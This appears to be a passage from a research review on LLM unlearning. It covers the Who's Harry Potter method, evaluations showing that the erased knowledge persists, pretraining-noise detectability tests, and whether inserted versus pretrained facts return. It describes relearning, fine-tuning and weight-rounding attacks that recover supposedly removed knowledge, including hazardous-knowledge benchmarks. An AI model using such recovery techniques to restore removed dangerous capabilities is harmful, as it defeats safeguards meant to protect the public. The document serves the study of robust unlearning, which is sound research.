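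Results on TOFU also seem to contradict it, since Yoon and colleagues recovered most of the forgotten names by fine-tuning on questions about other authors. Wording may explain the difference. The birthday sentences come in several wordings, and paraphrasing TOFU's forget set also stopped the names from returning. But Deeb and Roger also used several wordings for the pretrained facts, and those facts still returned.

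### A model that was meant to forget Harry Potter

MUSE trains a model on the Harry Potter novels before removing them, but the best-known early attempt at copyright unlearning tried to remove novels the model had learned in pretraining. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) introduced the WHP method and applied it to the chat version of Llama-2-7B. Unlearning took about one GPU-hour, compared with more than 184,000 GPU-hours for pretraining.

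When Eldan and Russinovich asked the new model to complete a sentence about Harry Potter's two best friends, it named a talking cat and a dragon. The probability of "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" fell from 22% to zero within 120 training steps, and no score on seven general benchmarks fell by more than 0.023. They wrote that the method effectively erased the model's ability to generate or recall Harry Potter content, and released the model for others to examine.

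In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the model that Eldan and Russinovich had released. It scored 77% below the original model on Eldan and Russinovich's own measure, in which GPT-4 rates how familiar a model's continuations are with the novels. On trivia questions it did about as well as the original, and better when it had to write short answers. Simple classifiers trained on the two models' internal states identified the correct answers to easy questions equally well. Lynch and colleagues suggest that the familiarity measure overstates how well the method works, because a high score requires terms from the novels, which the model was trained to avoid.

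This is strong evidence that unlearning hardly affected the knowledge behind the trivia answers, but it doesn't show that the model kept the novels themselves. Eldan and Russinovich were trying to imitate a model trained on everything except the books. Such a model would probably still name Ron and Hermione from reviews and fan pages. The main tests by Lynch and colleagues compare the released model only with the original, so we can't calculate a recovery share.

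Fine-tuning on 8,000 sentences from the novels also brought the familiarity score close to the original model's, but this is weaker evidence because training on the novels may re-teach them, a problem Hu and colleagues pointed out.

Researchers also disagree about whether the forgetting extends to other languages. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that the model readily gave facts about Harry Potter in Russian, such as that Dumbledore is a character in J. K. Rowling's novels. Lynch and colleagues translated their prompts into Spanish and Russian and found that the released model still scored below the original, but the original also did badly in both languages, which makes the comparison less informative. The Russian examples in the first paper are facts a model could learn without the books.

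The released model had also lost some knowledge of English mythology and the making of the Harry Potter films. This fits the view that pretrained knowledge is hard to separate from related knowledge.

### Noise planted during pretraining

Researchers can use random noise to test whether a model has forgotten pretraining data without needing a retrained model, because they can use probability theory to predict how a model that never saw the noise will behave. Bordt and Pawelczyk pretrained a model with 2.7 billion weights, and in about half of the training batches they added a random vector ξ to the numerical representation of one text. Shkabrii and colleagues then tried to make the model forget 48 of these texts.

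To detect the noise, they compute how the model's loss on the clean text would change with small changes to the text's representation. This gradient is ∇ in the formula, and ε is the standard deviation of the noise:

$$I = -\frac{\langle \nabla, \xi \rangle}{\varepsilon\,\|\nabla\|}$$

If the model has never met the noise, ξ has no particular relation to the gradient, and *I* follows a standard normal distribution with a mean of zero. Training on the noise tends to make *I* positive. Shkabrii and colleagues turn the 48 values into a single score,

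$$\text{detectability} = \frac{2}{48}\sum_{i=1}^{48}\Phi(I_i) - 1,$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The expected score is 0 for a model that never saw the noise. If every *I* were 1, the score would be 0.68.

Their own method, PINT, trains the model so that its internal state before each forgotten token carries no information about which token comes next. PINT made the noise undetectable while keeping 91% of the model's utility, and the best of six other methods kept only 63%. Utility here is the original model's perplexity divided by the unlearned model's, where perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Perplexity therefore rose by about 10% with PINT and by almost 60% with the best other method.

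Common methods could therefore remove this trace of pretraining only by seriously damaging the model. But the test measures whether the trace can be detected, and noise contains no facts to extract. Shkabrii and colleagues also chose texts from the last tenth of pretraining, where the trace is strongest, so the model was trained on this noise late, as it is with inserted facts.

The paper's other results do not consistently show that inserted facts are easier to remove than pretrained ones. On MUSE News, whose articles are inserted, every method reduced the model's utility by at least a third before the model answered questions about the articles as poorly as the retrained model. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, PINT lowered the accuracy of a 70-billion-weight Llama model from 53.0% to 27.6%, while lowering its MMLU score by only 0.2 percentage points. The forgetting may still be shallow,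 since the model was tested with ordinary questions and without a relearning attack.

Inserted facts can also be hard to separate from each other. Shkabrii and colleagues inserted the occupations and university majors of 1,024 invented people, then unlearned the occupations of 256 of them. RMU brought accuracy on occupations close to chance, but accuracy on majors also fell, from 99% to 19%. With PINT, accuracy on majors stayed at 97%.

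### Is the return of inserted facts a product of the set-up?

Deeb and Roger offer the most direct evidence, because they used the same model, unlearning methods and test for both kinds of fact. The pretrained facts returned after all three methods, while the inserted facts, which were birthdays, returned after only one. This suggests that being inserted was not the main reason the birthdays returned, since they would then have returned more readily than the pretrained facts.

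Evidence for the opposite view comes mainly from rounding the weights, which brought back inserted text on MUSE but not hazardous knowledge on WMDP. Whether rounding brings a fact back depends on how far unlearning moves the weights, and researchers can vary that distance for either kind of fact. The original Books model could still recite much of the novels after rounding to 4 bits, so it was the unlearning, rather than the insertion, that was too weak to survive rounding.

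Pretrained facts also aren't necessarily harder to unlearn just because inserted ones disappear faster, since fast forgetting can be very shallow. Refusal training, for example, quickly suppressed the names in TOFU but hardly protected them against relearning. The rapid collapse that Chew and colleagues observed therefore doesn't show that the invented people and landmarks were gone from the weights. Applying the recovery test to their matched subjects would show whether the real ones also return more readily than the invented ones.

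RMU is the exception in the birthday experiment, possibly because it usually changes only a few layers. In the model with hidden birthdays, facts remained because unlearning changed different layers from the ones that stored them. RMU may likewise leave most of a fact's traces intact, however the model learned it. Gradient difference can change every layer, which was apparently enough to remove birthdays the model had just learned, but not facts that appeared throughout pretraining.
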